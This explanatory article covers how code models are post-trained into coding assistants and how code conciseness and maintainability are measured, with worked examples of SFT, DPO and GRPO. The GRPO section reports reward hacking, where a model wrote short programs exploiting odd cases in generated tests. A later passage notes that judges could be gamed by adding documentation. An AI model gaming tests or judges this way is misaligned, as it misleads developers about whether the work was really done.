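# Training code models to be coding assistants that write concise, maintainable code

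## How is a code model turned into a coding assistant?

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code. It writes a program by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). A coding assistant takes a request in ordinary language and writes or changes code to meet it. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code are commercial examples. Developers turn a code model into an assistant by training it further. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) gives the usual order as pre-training on code, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model using a score for each answer.

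Most of this training aims to produce code that works, but someone also has to read the code, review it, and perhaps change it later when the requirements change. Conciseness and maintainability make that work easier. Conciseness is the absence of unneeded material in the reply, the code or the edit, and maintainability is how easily someone can understand the code and change it without breaking it. Each stage of training can strengthen or weaken these qualities, depending on what it rewards.

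### One request, before and after training

Take a small request: "Write a Python function that returns the even numbers in a list."

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of text and code, and has had no assistant training. Given a request to write a function, it continues the kind of document in which that request would probably appear. If that document might be a sheet of exercises, a likely continuation is another exercise, such as "Write a Python function that returns the odd numbers in a list". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives a similar example in which a base model, asked for the capital of France, may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. The base model could probably complete the function if the prompt were its opening line, but it hasn't learned to treat a request as something to answer.

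An assistant should return something like this, perhaps with one sentence of explanation, and then stop:

```python
def evens(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0]
```

The model also has to learn when to stop. In an exercise by Lambert, readers train a base model of about a billion parameters on human-written answers. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

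There is another correct answer to the request:

```python
def get_even_numbers(input_list):
    # Create an empty list to store the result
    result = []
    # Loop over every index in the list
    for i in range(len(input_list)):
        # Check whether the number is even
        if input_list[i] % 2 == 0:
            result.append(input_list[i])
        else:
            pass
    return result
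```

Both functions return the same output for any list of integers. Most experienced Python programmers would rather maintain the short one, though a beginner might learn more from the long one. Only some of the training methods below can detect this difference in maintainability.

### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers to instructions. Engineers first put every example into a fixed layout, with a special marker where the user's turn opens and another where the assistant's turn opens. The model reads the whole sequence and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes out the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, in a form equivalent to this:

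$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_j m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. If an answer had three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss would be $-\ln(0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.25) = 2.30$. If training raised all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.32.

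The factor $m_j$ is a mask that removes the request from the loss, although the model still reads the request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an assistant has to write answers, not predict what users will type, so a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The waste could be large with code. If a developer pastes in three hundred lines and asks for a change to one of them, nearly all of the loss without the mask would come from predicting the pasted file.

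The training loss conventionally still gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and answer tokens a weight of 1. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that a model may perform poorly on unfamiliar prompts if it gets no training signal from prompts, and that full weight on the answer can make it overfit to common response patterns. The paper proposes separate, adjustable weights for prompt and answer tokens.

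SFT trains the model to copy everything in the example answer. If the example answer to the even-numbers request is the long one, the loss raises the probability of "Create an empty list to store the result" by the same rule as it raises the probability of the code, so the choice of instruction dataset matters a lot for style. The loss also contains no bad answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that sees only examples to imitate gets little practice in telling a better answer from a worse one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness, which SFT shares with other forms of imitation. During training the model always continues from somebody else's correct text, but in use it continues from its own, so small errors can compound.

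### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write the ideal one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a coding assistant to explain why such judgements are useful. The assistant needs to recognise common programming mistakes to correct them, but the code it writes should resemble the good code in its training data, even if that code is rare.

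The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. For the even-numbers request, a reviewer might see the short and the long function side by side and choose the short one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a judge would prefer. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

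$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward. If the reward model scores the short function 1.2 and the long one 0.2, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model predicts that a judge would choose the short function 73% of the time.

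Training minimises $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ over all the pairs. For this pair the loss is 0.31. If the reviewer had chosen the long function instead, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores closer together and eventually swap their order. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A reward of 1.2 therefore means only that an answer is rated above one with a reward of 0.2, not that it is good in absolute terms. The label also doesn't record why the reviewer chose one function over the other. The reviewer may have disliked the comments, the index variable or the function's name, and the reward model has to learn from thousands of other pairs which of these features tends to go with winning.

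Next comes reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

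Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point, normally the model after SFT. The second part is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model in training has moved from the frozen copy, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the model in training writes. Suppose the short function has a reward of 1.2 and the model in training is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to write it as the frozen copy is. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty on that answer is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, which reduces the reward to 1.0.

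The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it was trained on. If the language model's answers move far enough from that text, some will be strange answers that score well by accident. Rafailov and colleagues also give this reason, and add that the penalty keeps the answers varied and stops the model from giving only a single high-reward reply.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty restrains the model. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability equals its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, this solution multiplies the odds of the better one by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs may not reach the exact solution, but a preference that judges show in 73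 of 100 comparisons can still become something the model does almost every time. Training could amplify a mild preference for comments among the judges in the same way.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge in this procedure with a language model, called an LLM judge. The model reads the two functions and says which is better, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria) in its instructions. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026; not Lambert's book of the same main title), describes this as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer with an AI's. The reward model, the objective and the KL penalty can all stay the same. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that AI and human labels gave comparable results on summarising and dialogue. A version that drops the reward model and takes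 scores directly from the judge during training did better than their standard RLAIF. None of those tasks was programming, so the results don't establish whether an AI judge can recognise maintainable code.

### From reward models to direct preference optimization

The three-stage recipe of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became famous when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A year later, Rafailov and colleagues showed that a simpler method could match or beat reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

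Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution described above and turns it round. If the ideal model follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the ideal model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, the rescaling constant, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to a prompt. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term cancels, and what remains is a loss that an engineer can compute from the two models alone:

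$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The log-ratio of an answer, $d(y)$, is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was at the start, and negative if training has made it less probable.

Before training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio of the short function is +2 (about 7.4 times as probable as before) and that of the long function is −3 (about a twentieth as probable). With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, the loss is 0.474. Each further update makes the short function more probable and the long one less probable, and the updates get smaller as the margin grows.

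The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred function becomes less likely. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred function and −6 for the rejected one again give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, although both functions are now less likely than at the start. Yin and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, whose starting probabilities are 0.3 for the preferred one, 0.2 for the rejected one and 0.5 for a third that appears in no preference pair. A model that moves these probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though most of the probability is now on an answer that nobody judged.

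When Yin and colleagues trained three small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) with DPO, the probability of the preferred answers fell along with that of the rejected ones, even when SFT had come first. They argue that whether this does harm depends on whether the preferred answer is already the best possible. A program that passes every test cannot be made more correct by that measure, so SFT is enough for correctness, and moving probability away from such a program makes the model worse. For conciseness or efficiency, the preferred answer may only be the better of two, and a model that moves probability to a third answer may find a better one. They therefore recommend SFT followed by DPO for those qualities, and their experiments on six kinds of code preference support this.

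### Rewards from running the code

Unlike most writing, code can be tested by running it. For the even-numbers request, a test might call the function on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and check that the result is `[2, 4]`. A test-based reward is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it does not, with no human or AI judge at that point. Many papers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

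The usual algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both algorithms need to know whether an answer did better or worse than expected. PPO trains a second network to estimate what to expect. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers is

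$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single round can change. (How the algorithm averages over tokens can also favour some answer lengths over others.)

For example, the model might sample four answers to the request. The short function and the long one both pass. The third answer is as tidy as the short one but tests `n % 2` without `== 0`, so it returns the odd numbers. The fourth deletes odd numbers from the list while looping over it, which makes the loop skip elements. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and so is their standard deviation if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are therefore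 +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Training reinforces the short and the long function equally, including every token of the long one's three comments and pointless `else: pass`. This happens because the tests check only what a program returns, not how it is written. Maintainability depends on how easily people can later read the code and make changes that nobody has requested yet, and today's tests cover neither. The problem remains as the model improves, because once all four sampled answers to a request pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from that request.

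To account for style, training needs a reward based on the code itself. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, separates rewards that come from deterministic tools (compilers, tests, program analysers) from rewards that come from learned evaluators, which judge qualities such as usefulness and readability. It also lists comparison with a reference solution as a source of reward. Deterministic tools give the same result every time, whereas a learned evaluator's scores can shift when its underlying model changes. One design in the survey uses a correctness gate, which gives the preference reward only after the code has run successfully.

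Suppose a judge awards code that passes such a gate up to 0.5 points for style, and gives the short function 0.5 and the long one 0.1.

| Answer | Test reward | Advantage | Test reward plus gated style score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short function | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.28 |
| Long function | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +0.68 |
| Tidy, but returns odd numbers | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Deletes while looping | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.98 |

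The short function now gets the larger advantage, but the long one's is still positive because two of its three competitors are broken. If all four answers pass, with two short functions scoring 1.5 and two long ones 1.1, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers worked and two were broken. They would be the same even if the style scores differed by only 0.04, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales whatever difference remains in a group. On easy requests, a tiny, arbitrary difference in a judge's style scores can therefore affect training as much as a failed test.

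Lambert describes a related effect with plain test rewards, where the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. If one answer in sixteen passes, its advantage is +3.9. Some teams leave the division out. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains one agent to write tests and another to repair code. When it trains the test writer, it only subtracts the mean, which would give +0.5 and −0.5 in the four-answer example.

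The same run sets the KL penalty to zero, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO now do so. This makes some sense if the tests are good, because a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the language model drifts away from familiar text, while a test keeps checking the same thing. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) trained a code model on automatically generated tests and found the penalty indispensable, because without it the model repeatedly produced very short programs that exploited odd cases in the tests and did not do the task. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It is a particular risk when training for concise code, since a short program may have left out the work rather than done it elegantly.

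### How current models combine the stages

Current recipes keep all these parts but run them on a much larger scale and in varying orders. According to Lambert's summary, Tülu 3, an open general-purpose model from 2024, was trained on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on about ten thousand prompts. The preference stage made the model's replies noticeably wordier.

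With the rise of coding agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps, it has become common to split training into branches. Developers give one model a shared round of SFT, then train several copies of it into specialists by reinforcement learning. They then merge the specialists' skills into a single model by distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to the specialists'. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4, but stresses that laboratories are far from agreed on this approach.

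*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the sizes for one such recipe. Its SFT stage uses 5.27 million examples, about half of them mathematics and code material distilled from other models. InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. The code specialist then trains on 16,000 prompts for 240 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, or nearly half a million sampled answers in total. Other specialists train on instruction following, mathematics and agent tasks. A final stage combines the specialists.

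Some teams have also begun to penalize waste. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model for command-line work, goes through two rounds of SFT and then reinforcement learning in environments where it can run programs. Its rewards include penalties for unnecessary computation, breaking the user's constraints and reward hacking, and the training system hides the final checks from the model. But the penalty on computation applies to how the agent works, and an efficient agent can still write code that is hard to read.

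Some reinforcement learning uses only a pass-or-fail reward. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) fine-tunes a 30-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, then applies GRPO to 2,847 problems. The system compiles and runs each program and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. That suits a contest, where nobody will maintain the winning entry. If the same method were used to train an everyday assistant, reinforcement learning would give the model no direct incentive to choose a short function over a longer one that also works, and its style would depend largely on the solutions it had imitated beforehand.

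## What do "concise" and "maintainable" mean for code, and can they be measured?

A team must be able to score concision and maintainability before it can reward them in code. Neither has a single agreed measure, and the usual measures sometimes rank the same two functions in opposite orders.

### Three kinds of conciseness

Developers may call an answer concise because the reply has little text around the code, because the code itself is short, or because the edit changes few existing lines. These can conflict. Suppose a file contains the long `get_even_numbers` from the previous section, and its owner asks the assistant to leave out negative numbers too. The smallest edit adds a condition to one line. Replacing the function's ten-line body with a single list comprehension produces the shortest code, but gives a reviewer more to check. The assistant could deliver either change on its own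 or with four paragraphs of explanation.

Words, lines of code and changed lines are all easy to count. But a lower line count doesn't show whether a model removed repetition or a necessary check for bad input. Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post for the software company Earendil, calls growth in lines of code a surprisingly effective sign of sloppy AI code, but expects the measure to stop being meaningful once anyone optimises for it.

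Short code can also be hard to follow. In a comparison by Dou and colleagues, language models tended to write shorter but more complicated code than the reference solutions (cited in Kadam's 2026 review, *Beyond Passing Tests*).

### What maintainability covers

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 treats maintainability as one of several characteristics of software quality (nine in the 2023 edition). *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) follows the 2011 edition in defining maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new circumstances. That edition divides maintainability into five qualities, given here with rough meanings: modularity (changing one part doesn't affect the others), reusability (parts can be used elsewhere), analysability (a reader can work out what a change would affect), modifiability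 (someone can make the change without breaking anything) and testability (tests can check the result).

Maintainability is defined in terms of future work, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask someone new to the code to make a change and time how long they take. Borg and colleagues did this with professional developers, as described below. This method is far too slow for reinforcement learning, where one training run may have to score half a million answers. Tools therefore count features of the code that are assumed to make later work harder.

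The simplest measure is the number of issues a static analyser reports, usually per thousand lines. Pylint flags the loop over `range(len(input_list))` in the long even-numbers function. The function has eight lines of code, excluding comments, so this one issue gives a rate of 125 per thousand. Real programs have much lower rates. The four models in Kadam's main experiment left between 21 and 29 maintainability issues per thousand lines when they answered in one attempt. The measure is flawed because adding eight harmless lines to the function would halve its rate without fixing anything.

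Cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. Tools calculate it by counting the decision points and adding one. The company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to better reflect the effort of reading code. It adds extra points for nested decisions.

Tools also commonly check for duplicated code and dead code. SonarQube, SonarSource's analyser, usually marks a block as duplicate only if at least ten consecutive statements or a hundred consecutive tokens match, so it misses small repetitions. Dead code is code that can never run or whose result is never used. A tool can easily spot a statement after a `return`, but proving that a Python function is never called is harder, because a program can look up functions by name while it runs.

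These rules leave out much of the ISO definition. In *A Note on Code Quality Score*, which describes an AI review system at Meta, Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) observe that rule-based tools handle formatting well but do poorly on modularity, readability, error handling and testability. They give this as one reason companies still rely mainly on human reviewers.

### Scoring a function by hand

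Here are two versions of a function that works out a percentage discount:

```python
def discount(member, weekday, senior):
    if member:
        if weekday:
            if senior:
                return 30
            return 20
        return 10
    return 0
```

```python
def discount(member, weekday, senior):
    if member and weekday and senior:
        return 30
    if member and weekday:
        return 20
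    if member:
        return 10
    return 0
```

They always return the same result, and each has eight lines. Radon, a Python analysis tool, counts every `if` and every `and` as a decision point. The nested version has three decision points and a cyclomatic complexity of 4, and the flat version has six and a complexity of 7. (Some tools ignore `and`, which would give both versions 4.)

The three `if` statements in the nested version add 1, 2 and 3 to its cognitive complexity, because each is one level deeper than the last, for a total of 6. In the flat version, each `if` adds 1 and each unbroken run of `and` adds 1, however long it is, for a total of 5.

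| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Flat | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Early returns | 8 | 4 | 3 |

A reward for low cyclomatic complexity would push a model towards the nested version, and a reward for low cognitive complexity would push it towards the flat one. The version in the last row checks `not member`, `not weekday` and `not senior` in turn and returns 0, 10 or 20 as soon as one of them is true. It does at least as well as the others on both measures, so the measures still have some use, even though they disagree about which of the two flawed versions is worse.

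One response is to merge several measures into a single number. The best-known attempt is the Maintainability Index. A common version is

$$\text{MI} = 171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L$$

where $L$ is the number of lines, $G$ the cyclomatic complexity and $V$ the Halstead volume, a measure of size based on the operators and operands in the code. Tools usually rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. Doubling the number of lines costs 11.2 points before rescaling, even if $V$ stays the same. Three extra branches cost 0.7. The index is mostly a measure of size.

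At the extreme, a formula like this gives its best score to empty code. Kadam reports that in a study of research software, effectively empty output had a Maintainability Index of 100% and no code smells (patterns that usually signal a design problem). Anyone who used the index as a reward would therefore have to restrict the reward to code that passes a correctness check. Kadam also reports that in the study of MaintainCoder, a system for generating maintainable code, the index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions. Some systems in that study scored well on the index, but their code became less correct once the requirements changed.

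Other measures also partly reflect size. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, which Kadam cites, complexity measures carried little information once the researchers controlled for length. Cognitive complexity has somewhat better support. Across about 24,000 human ratings of 427 snippets, it correlated with how long people took to understand code and how hard they rated it, though less clearly with whether they understood it correctly. Borg and colleagues prefer CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 based on more than 25 code smells, and cite a benchmark on which it did better than the Maintainability Index. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth.

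### Is code that passes its tests good enough?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one (METR, 2026). Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports. The maintainers, who decide what code enters their projects, would have refused to merge roughly half of the passing patches.

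That figure is already adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency. METR also gave them human patches that the projects had merged, and they approved only 68%, so an AI model with 34% of its patches approved would be scored at 50% of the human level. Besides style problems, the reviewers rejected patches for breaking other code or failing to fix the bug, which the tests had missed. The agents also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to a review as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

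A patch of a few lines shows little about what happens when an agent keeps building on its own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, an agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add other languages, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes. At each checkpoint the agent sees the new specification and its existing code, but not the hidden tests or the earlier conversation. If it tied the first version closely to Python, it has to work around that design or rewrite it.

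Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the code uses only once. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It gives each function $f$ a mass, based on its cyclomatic complexity $CC$ and its number of source lines $SLOC$, and then takes the share held by functions whose complexity is above 10:

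$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

A program might have one function of 100 lines with complexity 12, and ten functions of 9 lines, each with complexity 2. The big function has a mass of $12\times10=120$ and the small ones have $2\times3=6$ each, so erosion is $120/180$, or 0.67. Splitting the big function into two pieces below the threshold would bring erosion to zero, even if the split made no sense to a reader.

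Across 15 agents, erosion averaged 0.68 and verbosity 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion rose over 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the repositories' histories. One agent's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, as the agent wrote almost the same branches for each of seven command-line options.

The comparison is informative but imperfect. Orlanski and colleagues based their wasteful-code patterns partly on what they had seen agents write, which could make human code look better. The comparison also sets small programs built from scratch in a few steps against established repositories. And the benchmark provides limited evidence about code that passes all its tests, because the agents' code usually failed at least one hidden test. The best agent, running GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints.

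When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human averages or better. The share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Among the thirteen models that Kadam ran, those that solved more repository tasks also had much lower erosion on SlopCodeBench (a correlation of −0.97), so newer models may do better without such instructions.

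Field data is consistent with this. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the adopters after adoption, over the same months. The difference is the effect of Cursor if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

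After projects adopted Cursor, static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%, adjusted for codebase size. Duplication rose by 7%, which could have been chance. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. He and colleagues identified adopters by the Cursor configuration files in their repositories, so they could not tell how heavily anyone used the tool. Projects in the comparison group may have used other AI assistants, so the results estimate the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, rather than the effect of using AI at all.

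None of this shows that people found the code harder to change. Borg and colleagues tested that directly in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each received one of the resulting versions at random and extended it without AI. Those who extended AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in how long they took or in the quality of their code.

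This result need not contradict that of He and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different things. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and tested a single change to a single application, so a problem that builds up over months would not have appeared. He and colleagues found that projects with more warnings and complexity later slowed down, but they measured speed by lines added, which is an awkward measure if the goal is concise code. There is good evidence that agents produce more of the features that analysers count, but much less evidence about how much harder those features make the next developer's work.

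### Do the scores agree with people?

People often disagree about how readable code is. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) asked Java developers to rate the readability of 120 AI-written methods. The developers often differed, even though they had guidance on what to look for, and existing statistical models of readability tracked their ratings poorly. In earlier studies of the same kind, one person's ratings correlated at only about 0.5 with the group's average.

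Results for LLM judges range from useless to rather good. Kadam reports that on CoReEval, a readability benchmark by Ouédraogo and colleagues, the correlation between model and human scores was 0.25 for Java, lower than an older statistical model achieved. For Python it was 0.02, which is essentially no correlation. Sebastian compares asking a model to rate code from 1 to 10 to using a random number generator, though he says he is exaggerating a little.

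Kadam's own experiment came out very differently. Kadam rated 440 pieces of AI-written code from 1 to 5, using a rubric that described each level, and compared the ratings with length-corrected scores from an AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5. Their agreement was 0.74 on weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and that penalises large differences most. A second engineer rated 383 of the same pieces without seeing the other scores. Weighted kappa was 0.63 between the two people, and 0.70 between their average rating and the judge's scores.

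The choice of statistic does not explain the gap between 0.02 and 0.74, since Kadam's ratings also had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the judge. Several other differences might:

- The judge is newer, and it had a correction for length. Without one, a judge may partly be scoring how long the code is.
- Kadam's sample mixed strong and weak models, and included programs that did not work. It is easier to agree about code that ranges from tidy to broken than about snippets that are all reasonable.
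- A detailed rubric narrows the question. Two people asked whether code is "readable" may have different things in mind, and a judge cannot match an average that is itself mostly noise.
- Kadam designed the experiment and was also the first rater. The second rater was a colleague, and people at one company may share a taste that outside developers do not.

The last of these matters, but less than it might seem. Three more engineers at the company rated 114 of the pieces, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the judge's. That is still a clear relationship, but these raters were colleagues too. Running Kadam's judge on the CoReEval snippets would show how much of the improvement comes from the judge and how much from the choice of code and raters.

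A sample with a narrow range can also inflate agreement. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), nine language models agreed perfectly with an established readability classifier, but they and the classifier had labelled every class in the sample readable. A program that always answered "readable" would have done just as well. The nine models gave their highest scores to the two classes with the most documentation, which hints that a coding model could raise its scores from such judges by adding documentation without improving its code.

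An analyser did even better than the judge in Kadam's experiment. Its count of maintainability issues had a correlation of −0.81 with Kadam's ratings, so code with more issues tended to get lower ratings. This is a good result for a crude measure, but nobody had optimised the code specifically to satisfy the judge. The result does not show that a model trained to lower the count would write code that people like better.

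### What the quality benchmarks measure

Benchmarks with similar descriptions can measure different things. RACE puts a quality requirement in the prompt, such as a naming style, a limit on length or a number of modules, and checks whether the code meets it. Kadam points out that this tests how well a model follows instructions. A model could do well on RACE and still write sprawling code when the prompt sets no such requirement. When given five requirements at once, almost no model both met them all and produced working code.

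CODAL-Bench, which Weyssow and colleagues released with the preference dataset CodeUltraFeedback, uses an LLM judge to assess five things that developers may want: instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. A model can improve its explanation score with a longer reply, so a higher overall score does not imply a more concise assistant.

FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, comes closest to a code review. An agent works in a whole repository, and its change must first meet functional requirements. An LLM judge then applies a rubric that covers readability, documentation, modularity and adherence to the request. Cognition publishes the combined score beside the rate of correct solutions, and for the leading models that Kadam tested, the rubric lowered the score by between 1.3 and 7.6 points. METR's maintainers lowered the scores of older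 models by about 24 points. Part of that drop came from bugs that the tests had missed, and maintainers can also object to things that a rubric leaves out.

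## What does a model learn about style from example answers?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy everything in an example answer, so the model's default style depends on who wrote the examples and which ones the developers kept. Most filters on open datasets have checked whether the code works. A few teams have also rewritten or selected examples for style, but not all of them examined the style of the code their models then produced.

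### Who writes the examples

One early source of example answers was programmers' own edits. When programmers save a change in Git, the standard version-control system, they attach a short message describing it. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the message as the instruction, the file before the change as context and the file after it as the answer. They collected four terabytes of these changes, each limited to a single file, and kept about 742,000 whose messages read like instructions. A message had to begin with a capitalised command such as "Verify", contain more than one word and make no reference to outside material. These filters check only the message, so they don't remove messy code.

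Muennighoff and colleagues trained StarCoder, a model of about 16 billion parameters, on 5,000 of these edits and a set of ordinary chat dialogues. The share of buggy functions it could repair, averaged over six programming languages, rose from 13.4% to 27.0%. They think the edits taught it to make small, targeted changes, but they infer this from the repair rate, not from the size of the model's changes. When they used a dataset with many short answers, the model became biased towards short answers and explained code poorly. When every example answer was code, the model wrote code even when asked for an explanation.

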